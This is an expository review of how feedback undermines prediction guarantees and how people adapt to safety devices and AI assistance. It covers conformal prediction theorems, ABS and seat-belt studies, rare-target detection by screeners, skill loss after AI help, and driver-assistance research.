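Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both 90% coverage at equilibrium and prediction sets that exclude at least one outcome. Their proof uses two populations that look almost the same but have opposite equilibria. For example, the populations could be borrowers who respond to a bank's forecast of their chance of repaying. In population A, the actual chance is one percentage point above the forecast, up to 99%. In population B, it is one point below, down to 1%.

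| Forecast of repayment | Actual repayment in A | Actual repayment in B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 19% |
| 50% | 51% | 49% |
| 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Stable forecast | 99% (forecast 99%) | 1% (forecast 1%) |

If the bank starts with a forecast of 50% and retrains on exact data, its forecasts for A rise to 51%, 52% and eventually 99%, while those for B fall to 1%. In both populations, the outcome moves one point for each point of change in the forecast, so L is 1. Retraining sets the next forecast equal to the last outcome, so the loop gain is also 1.

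The bank can answer "repays", "defaults" or "either" for each borrower. At equilibrium, the only single answer that achieves 90% coverage is "repays" in population A and "defaults" in population B. A bank that doesn't know which population it has must answer "either", which is always correct but gives no information about whether the borrower will repay.

With enough data, the bank could tell these two populations apart. But for any fixed amount of data, Mahrous and Di Pietro can make the one-point gap too small to detect reliably, and shrinking it moves the two equilibria further apart. When they simulated such pairs with 5,000 or more observations, their method returned "either" in over 99.7% of runs.

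The theorem concerns what a developer can guarantee for all populations within a given response bound, and a bound of 1 or more allows pairs like A and B. Conformal prediction may still work for some strongly responsive populations. The theorem is also consistent with Li and colleagues' success with a response bound of 1.38, because they measured the response on a different scale and their method looks for a threshold that meets an error limit, not for the equilibrium of retraining. Their method can also stay at the safe threshold, which is equivalent to answering "either".

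### How much data a weaker response requires

If L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but needs more data. The proof again compares two populations, now with repayment rates of a + Lθ and a + d + Lθ, where θ is the forecast. The rates differ by d at every forecast, but by the loop-gain formula the stable forecasts differ by d/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, a 0.1-point difference in the data becomes a 1-point difference between the stable forecasts.

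The bank therefore has to measure the response 1/(1 − L) times as precisely. Doubling the precision of an estimate takes four times as much data, so the sample must grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which Mahrous and Di Pietro call the "price of performativity".

| L | Error multiplied by | Data needed, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 11 times |
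| 0.9 | 10 | 100 times |

These factors leave out constants. In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, keeping coverage within two points of the target took about 107/(1 − L)² + 97 observations. That is roughly 200 observations with no feedback and 1,300 at L = 0.7, or about six times as many, compared with the eleven times that 1/(1 − L)² alone would give. The method proven to come close to the 1/(1 − L)² rate also requires a smooth, strongly convex loss. A more general method may need up to 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data.

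### Why stable mixtures do not solve the problem

Farina and Perdomo showed that a developer who randomizes among several models can find a stable mixture no matter how people respond. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because populations A and B both have stable models. The bank can't tell which one it is heading for.

The two results also use different measures of success. Farina and Perdomo compare a mixture's average loss with the loss of other models on the same data. Suppose the bank forecasts 50%. In population A, 51% of borrowers repay, so a forecast of 51% would have fitted better, but it would have lowered the average squared error by only 0.01² = 0.0001. In population B, 49% repay, and a forecast of 49% would have lowered the error by the same amount. By this measure, 50% is almost perfectly stable in both populations, even though the true equilibria are at 99%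 and 1%.

A prediction set has to exclude at least one answer and still contain the truth 90% of the time, and a low average loss is not enough to ensure that. Mahrous and Di Pietro make the same distinction for Perdomo's proof that forecasts can always match outcomes on average. A forecast of 50% can be exactly right about the odds, but no single answer based on it would be right 90% of the time.

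### A long-run average with no response bound

A developer can also drop the response bound and accept a weaker guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts a working error rate after every case, and that rate determines how wide the next prediction set will be. With a target of 10% and the paper's step size, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set wider. Each hit raises the rate by 0.05 points, a ninth as much.

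If the working rate falls below zero, the method includes every possible answer, so it can't miss and the rate rises again. If the rate goes above 100%, the method includes no answers, so it must miss and the rate falls. This keeps the working rate from drifting far outside that range, which in turn limits how far the misses can drift from 10%. Starting from a working rate of 10%, the total number of misses always stays within 181 of a tenth of the cases.

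| Cases so far | Guaranteed share of misses |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% to 28.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2% to 11.8% |
| 100,000 | 9.8% to 10.2% |

The proof doesn't depend on where the cases come from, so it holds even if people change their behavior in response to every prediction set. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the shares of Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, and on a reconstruction of the 2020 US presidential election night. For the shares, ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive version did not. In the election test, the ordinary version's coverage dropped whenever the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive version stayed near 90%. Neither share prices nor votes were reacting to the predictions, so these tests don't show how useful the sets would be under feedback.

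The long-run average doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. A system could include every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time, and its coverage would be exactly 90%. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes both points. With Gibbs and Candès's settings, a method whose working rate is 10% could miss 23 times in a row before it had to include every answer. The average also counts all cases equally, so the misses could fall on the most expensive claims.

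Enforcing the average error rate more strictly can make individual predictions worse. Over a million independent cases, even a perfect method with a 10% chance of missing each case would typically be about 300 misses above or below 100,000. A method that must always stay within 181 of 100,000 has to correct for luck by making some prediction sets too wide and others too narrow.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a developer can enforce the limit with no loss of performance beyond a constant factor if the permitted difference grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of cases. Any tighter limit causes a growing loss of performance when the data are stable. Their method achieves the best possible rate and uses ordinary conformal prediction unless the running total is about to break the limit.

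Gibbs and Candès's method also requires the true answer after each prediction. A stock trader gets it the next day. The insurance company may never learn of the errors its reviewers don't catch, so it couldn't count the errors that matter most to it.

### Who sets the response bound

Performative Risk Control and the transfer theorem both replace one assumption about people with another. If a bank guesses τ, its proof is valid only if the guess is high enough. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true bound is usually unknown. They suggest using knowledge of the application to estimate its likely range and choosing a τ high enough to cover it. They also note that some values of τ below their calculated bound still kept the error rate under the limit. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L before full deployment, for example with a pilot. If L is 1 or more, they advise limiting how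 strongly the predictions affect decisions, because collecting more data would not help.

These replies are reasonable but limited. Ordinary risk control also relies on an assumption about the response, which is that there is none. A bank that allows for some response therefore assumes less than one that allows for none. A modest mistake in τ also does limited damage. If τ is set to 1, the true bound is 1.5 and the threshold moves by 0.1, Li and colleagues' inequality implies that the error rate can exceed its limit by at most 0.5 × 0.1, or five percentage points. Bloem and colleagues wanted controllers to fail gradually in this way.

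A sudden jump in behavior is more serious because no value of τ is then large enough. Farina and Perdomo describe limits on the response as "necessary in theory, yet patently false in practice". Their examples include doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a fixed cutoff. The lending example avoids this problem by assuming that applicants' scores are spread out, but applicants who know the cutoff may bunch just above it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) shows that applicants who respond in the way economists usually assume can break the response bound if a tiny change in the cutoff brings a disproportionately large group within reach of it. It also constructs a population that satisfies a response bound but has no stable model, so the transfer theorem has no equilibrium to apply to.

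Working in steps would at least reveal a jump soon after it happened, since the bank collects new data at each threshold. But Li and colleagues' procedure never raises the threshold again. If the new data showed an error rate of 40%, the procedure would stop because there was no room for another step, and it would return the threshold that had just failed. A bank that isn't sure of its τ should add a rule for going back to the last threshold that worked.

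Both credit experiments, like the work of Perdomo and colleagues, assume a formula for how applicants respond. A bank has no such formula for its customers, and the insurance company has none for its reviewers.

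## Controlled trials of how people adapt to safety devices and AI assistance

A designer can measure how strongly people respond to a device by running a randomized trial, in which people chosen at random get the device and are compared with others who don't. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the device caused the difference. Researchers have run such trials on car brakes and AI assistants. Laboratory experiments have also measured how well people find things that rarely appear, such as the errors a reviewer looks for in a reliable AI system's work.

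### Whether people give back all of the benefit

Suppose a new brake would reduce a driver's risk of an accident by 20% if the driver kept driving the same way. Researchers disagree about how much of that reduction remains once drivers get used to the brake.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that drivers adapt to safety devices in ways that cancel the entire safety benefit. According to his theory of *risk homeostasis*, people accept a certain level of risk in return for the benefits of driving, such as arriving sooner. If they feel safer than that, they drive faster or pay less attention until the risk returns to that level. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, Wilde points out that fatal accident rates in seven countries rose and fell with the economy, and attributes this to changes in how much risk people accepted. On this view, better brakes won't lower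 the accident rate for long, but economic incentives might. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes a similar argument from the late 1930s, that a driver soon learns the shorter stopping distance of better brakes and then leaves only the same relative margin as before.

The rival hypothesis is *partial compensation*, in which drivers offset only part of the safety benefit by taking more risks. Suppose that for every point of extra safety drivers feel, they take risks that add half a point back. The gain is then −0.5, and by the loop-gain formula the 20-point reduction shrinks to 20/1.5, or about 13 points. A stronger reaction would shrink the reduction further but never eliminate it, because these drivers react only to the safety they still feel. Under homeostasis, by contrast, drivers keep adjusting until they feel no difference, as a thermostat heats a room until it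 reaches the set temperature.

### The Munich taxi trial

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. In the early 1980s, ABS had done well in tests, but few cars had it. While it was still rare, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested Wilde's prediction that ABS would not reduce accidents, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

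Wilde, whose theory the study tested, describes the results in his book *Target Risk* (1994). The company's cabs had 747 accidents in three years. Those with ABS had a slightly higher accident rate than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Observers also took 113 rides as ordinary passengers. The drivers didn't know their driving was being studied, and the observers didn't know which brakes a cab had, so the observers' expectations could not bias their ratings. They rated the drivers with ABS as taking bends more sharply, keeping to their lanes less accurately and causing more conflicts with other traffic.

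The trial recorded too few accidents to distinguish homeostasis, in which drivers' adaptation cancels the whole safety benefit, from partial compensation that leaves a benefit of a few percent. If the two groups had about the same number of accidents and drove equally far, chance alone could easily make their accident rates differ by 15%. The trial would probably have detected a true reduction of 20%, so it is good evidence against a large remaining benefit, but it would more often than not have missed a reduction of 10%.

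The behavioral data also come from later years than the accidents, so they make it plausible, but don't prove, that rougher driving caused the disappointing accident rate. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including being inattentive because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

### Drivers who did not compensate

*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) describes a closed-course experiment in which Smiley and Rochford found that drivers compensated for antilock brakes (ABS). Forty drivers heard about the benefits of ABS and then drove a car that had it. Another 40 drove with standard brakes. Half of each group practiced hard braking first. The drivers with ABS who had practiced drove faster on both wet and dry surfaces.

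Mazzae and colleagues, who worked for or with the US road-safety agency NHTSA, looked for the same effect on public roads. They lent 12 commuters cars fitted with recording equipment for two months each. The ABS worked for one month, and for the other the researchers removed its fuse and hid every sign that the car had it. They told the drivers the study was a test of the recording equipment. They found no significant difference between the two conditions in speed, acceleration, steering, following distance, lane changes or overtaking. They did find differences between younger and older drivers using the same measurements, so the method could detect some effects, but 12 drivers are too few to rule out a small change.

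An earlier study in the same program measured the speed of passing cars at several sites in Ohio and used their license plates to identify which cars had ABS. Cars with ABS were slightly faster on average at every site, but again the differences were not significant.

Differences in what drivers knew about their brakes may explain the conflicting results. Smiley and Rochford attributed the changes they saw more to drivers' knowledge that they had ABS than to the practice. In a national telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues cite, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had ABS. People are unlikely to take more risks because of a device they have never noticed. The taxi drivers, however, spent their working days in the same kind of cab, so they had plenty of chances to learn what its brakes could do.

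People also need a way to respond. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggest that people restore the old level of risk only where changing their behavior can offset the added safety. In a simulator that allowed this, they found that drivers overcompensated on specific behaviors. The response to a safety device can therefore offset anywhere from none of its benefit to more than all of it, so a designer can't apply a figure from one device to another without checking that people notice both and can react to both.

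### Searching for something that is rarely there

Drivers compensate for a device they know about. A reviewer can change without any such knowledge, simply because errors become rare.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people who search images for a target miss it more often when few of the images contain one. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Laboratory studies usually put a target in half of the images. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%, even though nothing else about the task changes.

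Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated two possible causes of a missed target. A person's *sensitivity* is how well they can tell a target from everything else, and their *criterion* is how much evidence they need before they report one. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not detectably change. The true shift may be smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favor striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

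Expertise gave no detectable protection. The best evidence from a real workplace is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers secretly added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. Half of the added cases showed cancer, but there were so few of them that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists saw showed cancer. Each added case went to one radiologist. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

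| | About 1% of cases show cancer (clinic) | 50% of cases show cancer (laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence, but argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder for apparently real patients than for an experiment. But the false alarm rate suggests that something changed besides how much evidence the radiologists demanded. Under the standard model of such decisions, demanding more evidence would by itself have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. The radiologists may have searched less thoroughly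 in the clinic, although with 50 healthy cases the gap could also be due to chance.

Airport staff show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained screeners checked five sets of X-rayed bags. They were better at finding weapons in the fourth set, where weapons were common, and stayed better in the fifth, where weapons were rare again. Caruso and colleagues note that laboratory studies with radiologists have produced mixed results. In one study cited by Evans and colleagues, disease prevalence did not change how well readers could tell diseased cases from healthy ones overall, but a later reanalysis found changes in their confidence consistent with a shift in their criterion for calling a case diseased.

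Feedback may explain some of the variation. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, so people learn not to expect a target. Caruso and colleagues also describe two recent experiments, one on road hazards and one on cancerous blood cells, in which the effect appeared only with feedback. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the problem for reviewers who seldom find out what they missed.

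### How a more reliable system weakens its checker

The insurance company measured its reviewers' catch rate on a batch of outputs with known errors. Such a batch needs plenty of errors to keep the test short. Suppose half of its outputs are wrong and the reviewers perform like the radiologists, missing 12% of errors in such a batch but 30% when only 1% of outputs are wrong. If the deployed system's error rate is 1%, the company would expect 120 wrong outputs to go out in every 100,000 cases, but 300 would.

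The same mistake can happen without a test batch. If the company improves its AI system, the reviewers see fewer errors and become less likely to report the ones that remain, even if nobody has told them to relax and they still read every case.

A system that makes fewer errors still usually leaves fewer uncaught. With the radiologists' miss rates, the share of cases with an uncaught error is 50% × 12% = 6% at high prevalence and 1% × 30% = 0.3% at low prevalence. Errors became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only two and a half times, so the reviewers' extra misses cancelled a small part of the benefit. To cancel all of it, as in risk homeostasis, the miss rate would have to double each time the error rate halved.

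When errors are already extremely rare, making them rarer may not reduce the number that reach the customer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If players miss 8% of the items that appear in 1% of bags, those items get through in 0.08% of bags, but if they miss 73% of the items that appear in 0.15% of bags, those get through in 0.11%. These figures are rough because each group mixes items that differ in frequency and possibly in difficulty.

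These numbers can't be applied directly to insurance claims, because finding a tumor or a knife in an image is a different task from noticing a wrong figure in a document, and a reviewer of AI output also sees an answer that looks finished. The numbers do show that a catch rate measured at one error rate is unreliable at another. The effect is also hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines one remedy, inserting known targets into the work, but notes that most earlier attempts had little success.

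### Working with AI help and then without it

A reviewer who uses AI may also lose, or never acquire, the skill needed to check it. Researchers usually study this by giving people an AI assistant, taking it away, and comparing their performance with that of people who never had it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and those in the AI group could get instant answers from GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip problems and faced no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

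| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except for skipping in the second experiment.

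In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This rule was flawed because weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers, so more of them stayed in than in the other group. The second experiment excluded people based on a test they took before they had access to the AI. The gap between the groups in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to six, and the better exclusion method makes six the more believable figure for fractions.

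In that experiment, participants who said they mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, reports that people who had requested AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had not. The researchers randomized what the help cost but not who asked for it, so the difference may not be an effect of the help.

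Trials that randomize the form of the help give firmer evidence. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Sungu, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave nearly a thousand high-school students one of two AI tutors or none. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarizes the results. A plain chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well as the control group in the exam. Students who used the plain chatbot felt they had learned just as much as their classmates, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. A company that asks its reviewers whether their skills have declined may get similarly misleading answers.

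Results from other trials differ even in the direction of the effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they later took alone, and the gain was still there after a week. Fan cites a trial with 117 participants in which ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on knowledge, and another with 120 in which chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days. In a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools, *One Click Away* found that access to an AI tutor raised math scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as the same practice platform did without AI.

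The results are easiest to reconcile if the effect depends on how much of the thinking people still do themselves. Fan finds this pattern across the literature but stresses that no trial has proved it, because researchers can assign people an interface but can't control how they use it.

### From students to reviewers

People who score lower than a control group after using AI may have learned less rather than lost a skill. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that the control group often spends the same time practicing. To show a loss, researchers would need comparable tests from before and after the AI use. Trattner also cites a 2024 experiment on decision-making in which people did better with AI and, once it was removed, did no worse than before.

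Most participants in these trials were students or beginners, so the results are more relevant to the insurance company's new reviewers than to people who processed claims for 20 years before the AI arrived. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) is the most relevant to training new reviewers. They asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library and did not finish significantly faster. They were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, the skills needed to check AI-written code.

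Few trials measure checking directly. Trattner describes an experiment in which people judged news headlines with help from an AI fact-checker that made mistakes. Its advice could make them worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In a four-week study, people discussed news claims with an AI and judged new claims immediately afterward. Their accuracy on the new claims declined from week to week, but the study had no group without AI over the same period, so the decline may have had another cause.

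### What a trial holds fixed

Trials are the best way to find out whether a system changes people's behavior, and they can show that the change is fast, as in Liu and colleagues' sessions, which lasted about 15 minutes. But most trials only compare people with and without the system, while a response bound requires measurements at several strengths. Caruso and colleagues come closest to providing one. Across their 62 comparisons, the shift in the criterion grew roughly linearly, by about 0.05 standard deviations for each additional percentage point of difference in prevalence. However, few of those studies had prevalence below 1%, and a good AI system may make errors less often than that.

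A short trial can also underestimate a response that builds up over time, as it does in Brown and colleagues' model of a population with memory. The NHTSA drivers had each type of brake for a month. Liu and colleagues tested people once, immediately after taking the AI away, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or grow over months of use.

A randomized trial also can't detect responses that affect both groups equally. If the Munich taxi company had decided that cabs with better brakes could keep to a tighter schedule, and had applied that schedule to its whole fleet, both groups of drivers would have hurried and the difference between them would have stayed the same. A trial of prescription software among a hospital's pharmacists can show whether they check less carefully, but not whether the hospital will later employ fewer of them. Researchers could detect staffing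 cuts by randomly assigning whole hospitals, but they would still miss the effect of a regulator relaxing its staffing rules for every hospital because of the software.

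## What crash and driving records show about adaptation

Records of crashes and everyday driving can cover whole countries and many years, and they include people such as pedestrians, whom a trial of drivers leaves out. But nobody assigned the safety device at random, so if deaths fall after a new law takes effect, the cause may be the law, the economy or better ambulances. Researchers have argued about how to interpret these records since 1975, when an economist concluded that American car-safety rules had not reduced deaths.

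### Peltzman's study of car-safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how many lives these features had saved.

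*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes a model in which drivers want both safety and *driving intensity*, which covers speed, thrills and whatever else they gain by driving less carefully. More intensity brings a higher risk of death. In the model, a safety feature reduces that added risk, so drivers choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

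Suppose risk is proportional to intensity and the new features cut the risk at any given intensity by 20%. If drivers then raise their intensity by 10%, their risk is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 times what it was, so they keep a 12% reduction. They would have to raise intensity by 25% to cancel the benefit. The model predicts the direction of the change but not its size, so Peltzman needed data.

He fitted a statistical model to US deaths before the rules, using factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. He then projected it forward to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. His data covered 1947 to 1972. He concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He also found a shift in deaths from drivers to pedestrians and more accidents that damaged property. Padded dashboards don't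 protect pedestrians, so extra pedestrian deaths would be a sign that people were driving less carefully.

The claim of a full offset depends heavily on the projection. If the features prevented 10% of deaths but the projection was 10% too low, the comparison would show no effect. The summary of Peltzman's own monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), makes the weaker claim that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". That is much easier to believe than an increase that exactly cancels the benefit.

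In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths from seat belts and from designs that met the federal standards. Crandall and Graham later extended the data to 1981. According to Vrolix, they added factors Peltzman had left out, including car weight and the shares of driving done by trucks and on rural roads. They also found signs of extra pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

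### What happened after seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws provide a better test because each changed one thing on a known date. Britain's law took effect on 31 January 1983. Harvey and Durbin, as summarized by Vrolix, estimated that it reduced casualties among car drivers by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They cautioned that other factors might explain the increases. Evans and Graham compared US states from 1975 to 1987 and found about 8% fewer deaths in cars, but more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists in many states.

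Several later studies used the share of people who wear belts instead of the date of the law. This measure seems more direct, but people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison can make belts appear to increase deaths.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. They compared each state with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between states. They used only the changes in belt use that the laws produced, since a new law raises belt use even if the roads are no more dangerous. Laws that let police stop a car just for an unworn belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, while laws that let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else raised it by about 11.

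The table gives the estimated change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%.

| Method | People in cars | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing states with one another | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Comparing each state with itself | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Using only changes due to the laws | −1.3% | −0.4% (not significant) |

The effect on people outside cars disappears once the method accounts for the reasons people wear belts. Without that adjustment, the top row looks like strong evidence for Peltzman, and Cohen and Einav note that earlier studies had reported similar results.

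A statistically insignificant result does not rule out some compensation. The margin of error around the last figure allows an increase of up to about 2% in deaths outside cars. About 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 outside them died each year. If belt use rose from 68% to 90%, the estimates imply roughly 1,300 fewer deaths in cars and, at the upper end of the margin, about 280 more outside them. Those additional deaths would offset only about a fifth of the benefit.

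Seat belts saved fewer lives than engineers expected. Laboratory evidence suggests that a belt prevents 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes. If it prevents 45% and nobody changes how they drive, raising belt use from 68% to 90% should reduce occupant deaths by about 14%. The federal government expected to save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav's estimates range from about 1,500 to 3,000. Careless driving might explain part of this gap, especially if it mostly endangers people in cars, as speeding on an empty road at night does. But people who start wearing belts because of a law may also differ from those who already wore them, so the gap doesn't measure how much drivers compensated.

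The estimate for people in cars has held up. Anderson and colleagues (2023) reproduced it in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, then added 22 years of data and used a method that allows a law's effect to differ between states and over time. In the new analysis, the stricter kind of law was associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths in cars, according to FORRT's page on *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, part of an online atlas of replications.

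### Hedlund's conditions for compensation

In a lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund (2000) reviewed the evidence for and against risk compensation. Vrolix describes the four conditions he gave for when people are likely to compensate:

- *Visibility*: they notice the safety measure.
- *Effect*: it changes how the task feels, how they perform it or how safe they think they are.
- *Motivation*: they have something to gain by behaving differently.
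- *Control*: they are free to do so.

If any of these is missing, Hedlund expected little or no compensation. This makes it unlikely that drivers fully offset the benefits of the 1960s rules. Drivers notice a seat belt every time they fasten it, but they can't feel the effect of an energy-absorbing steering column until they crash. Unless someone tells them about the column, it gives them no reason to drive faster.

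The conditions also fit the mixed results for antilock brakes. Munich's taxi drivers knew their brakes well and could earn more fares by hurrying. Vrolix cites several studies in which drivers compensated more for devices that prevent crashes, such as antilock brakes, than for devices that reduce injuries, such as airbags. Drivers get a response from better brakes every time they use them, while most never see their airbag inflate.

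People can also respond differently to the same device. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) cites one study in which a helmet had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster when wearing one.

Hedlund's list has no numbers, so almost any result can be made to fit it afterwards. If drivers in Munich hadn't compensated for antilock brakes, one could have said the brakes weren't visible enough. It is fairer to test the list on a technology that arrived after he wrote it.

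### Months of driving with assistance

*Level 2* driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, controls steering and speed together, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It meets Hedlund's conditions almost perfectly because drivers can see it working, it does most of the physical work of driving, and they can pick up a phone unless something in the car stops them.

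The safety case for Level 2 automation also depends mainly on the driver paying attention, an assumption that becomes false when the driver stops watching. A seat belt, by contrast, still protects a driver who speeds.

Cretch, Spray and colleagues at Britain's National Centre for Social Research examined 59 studies of driver assistance systems for the Department for Transport. Their report, *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), found that drivers generally paid less attention with assistance than without it. They looked away from the road more, checked their mirrors less and anticipated fewer hazards.

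The best evidence on long-term use comes from *naturalistic* studies, which record people's ordinary driving. One by Dunn and colleagues ran for 20 months. Drivers who were used to the system were nearly twice as likely to do something else, such as use a phone, when it was on as when they drove manually. Less experienced drivers tended to do this less with the system on. This fits the idea that people relax as they learn to trust the system, but drivers also choose when to turn it on. If they mostly use it on easy stretches of motorway, some would have picked up their phones there anyway.

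Not every study found that attention collapsed. In a naturalistic study of Tesla owners, drivers using Autopilot kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time. They looked elsewhere for an average of six to seven seconds a minute, which is harmless if split into quick glances but dangerous if the driver looks away for that long at once.

Four road studies found that drivers were as engaged when using the system as when driving without it, but all of their participants were new to it. Studies that included experienced users found less engagement. The studies of newcomers mostly used physical or behavioral measures, while the studies with experienced users asked people how engaged they felt, so the difference may not be due to experience alone.

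The effect of driver assistance on tiredness also depends on length of exposure. A study with 16 people and 40 minutes of driving found no difference in sleepiness between driving with and without assistance. Studies with longer drives and more people found that assistance made drivers drowsier, although in one of them mainly at night.

Interviews and surveys help explain these changes. In one American study, some drivers thought the steering was so good that they didn't need to intervene. In a survey of 1,137 users in the Netherlands, 1% admitted to sleeping at least occasionally while the system drove. People tend to underreport this, so the true figure may be higher.

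Experience can also make drivers more careful. In one study, people who had just driven a Level 2 car on the road for the first time trusted it less to handle rain, darkness or a deer crossing the road. But in Japanese simulator studies, drivers who lost trust after a failure regained it after the system had worked without errors for a while. When failures are rare, drivers therefore have plenty of time to forget that the system can fail.

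There is much less evidence about speed. The government's review mentions one study in which speeding was more common in cars with Level 2 systems, but it doesn't establish how speed changes as drivers gain experience.

There is fairly good evidence that people do other things while the system drives, but only weak evidence on how this develops over months. Many studies covered a single drive, often with a researcher in the car and instructions about when to use the system. Comparing experienced owners with beginners is a poor substitute for following the same people over time, because people who buy such a car may have been keen to hand over the driving from the start. The review also calls for comparisons of crashes with and without these systems, which researchers need before they can say how much of the benefit drivers' inattention cancels.

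### A safety proof that depends on other drivers

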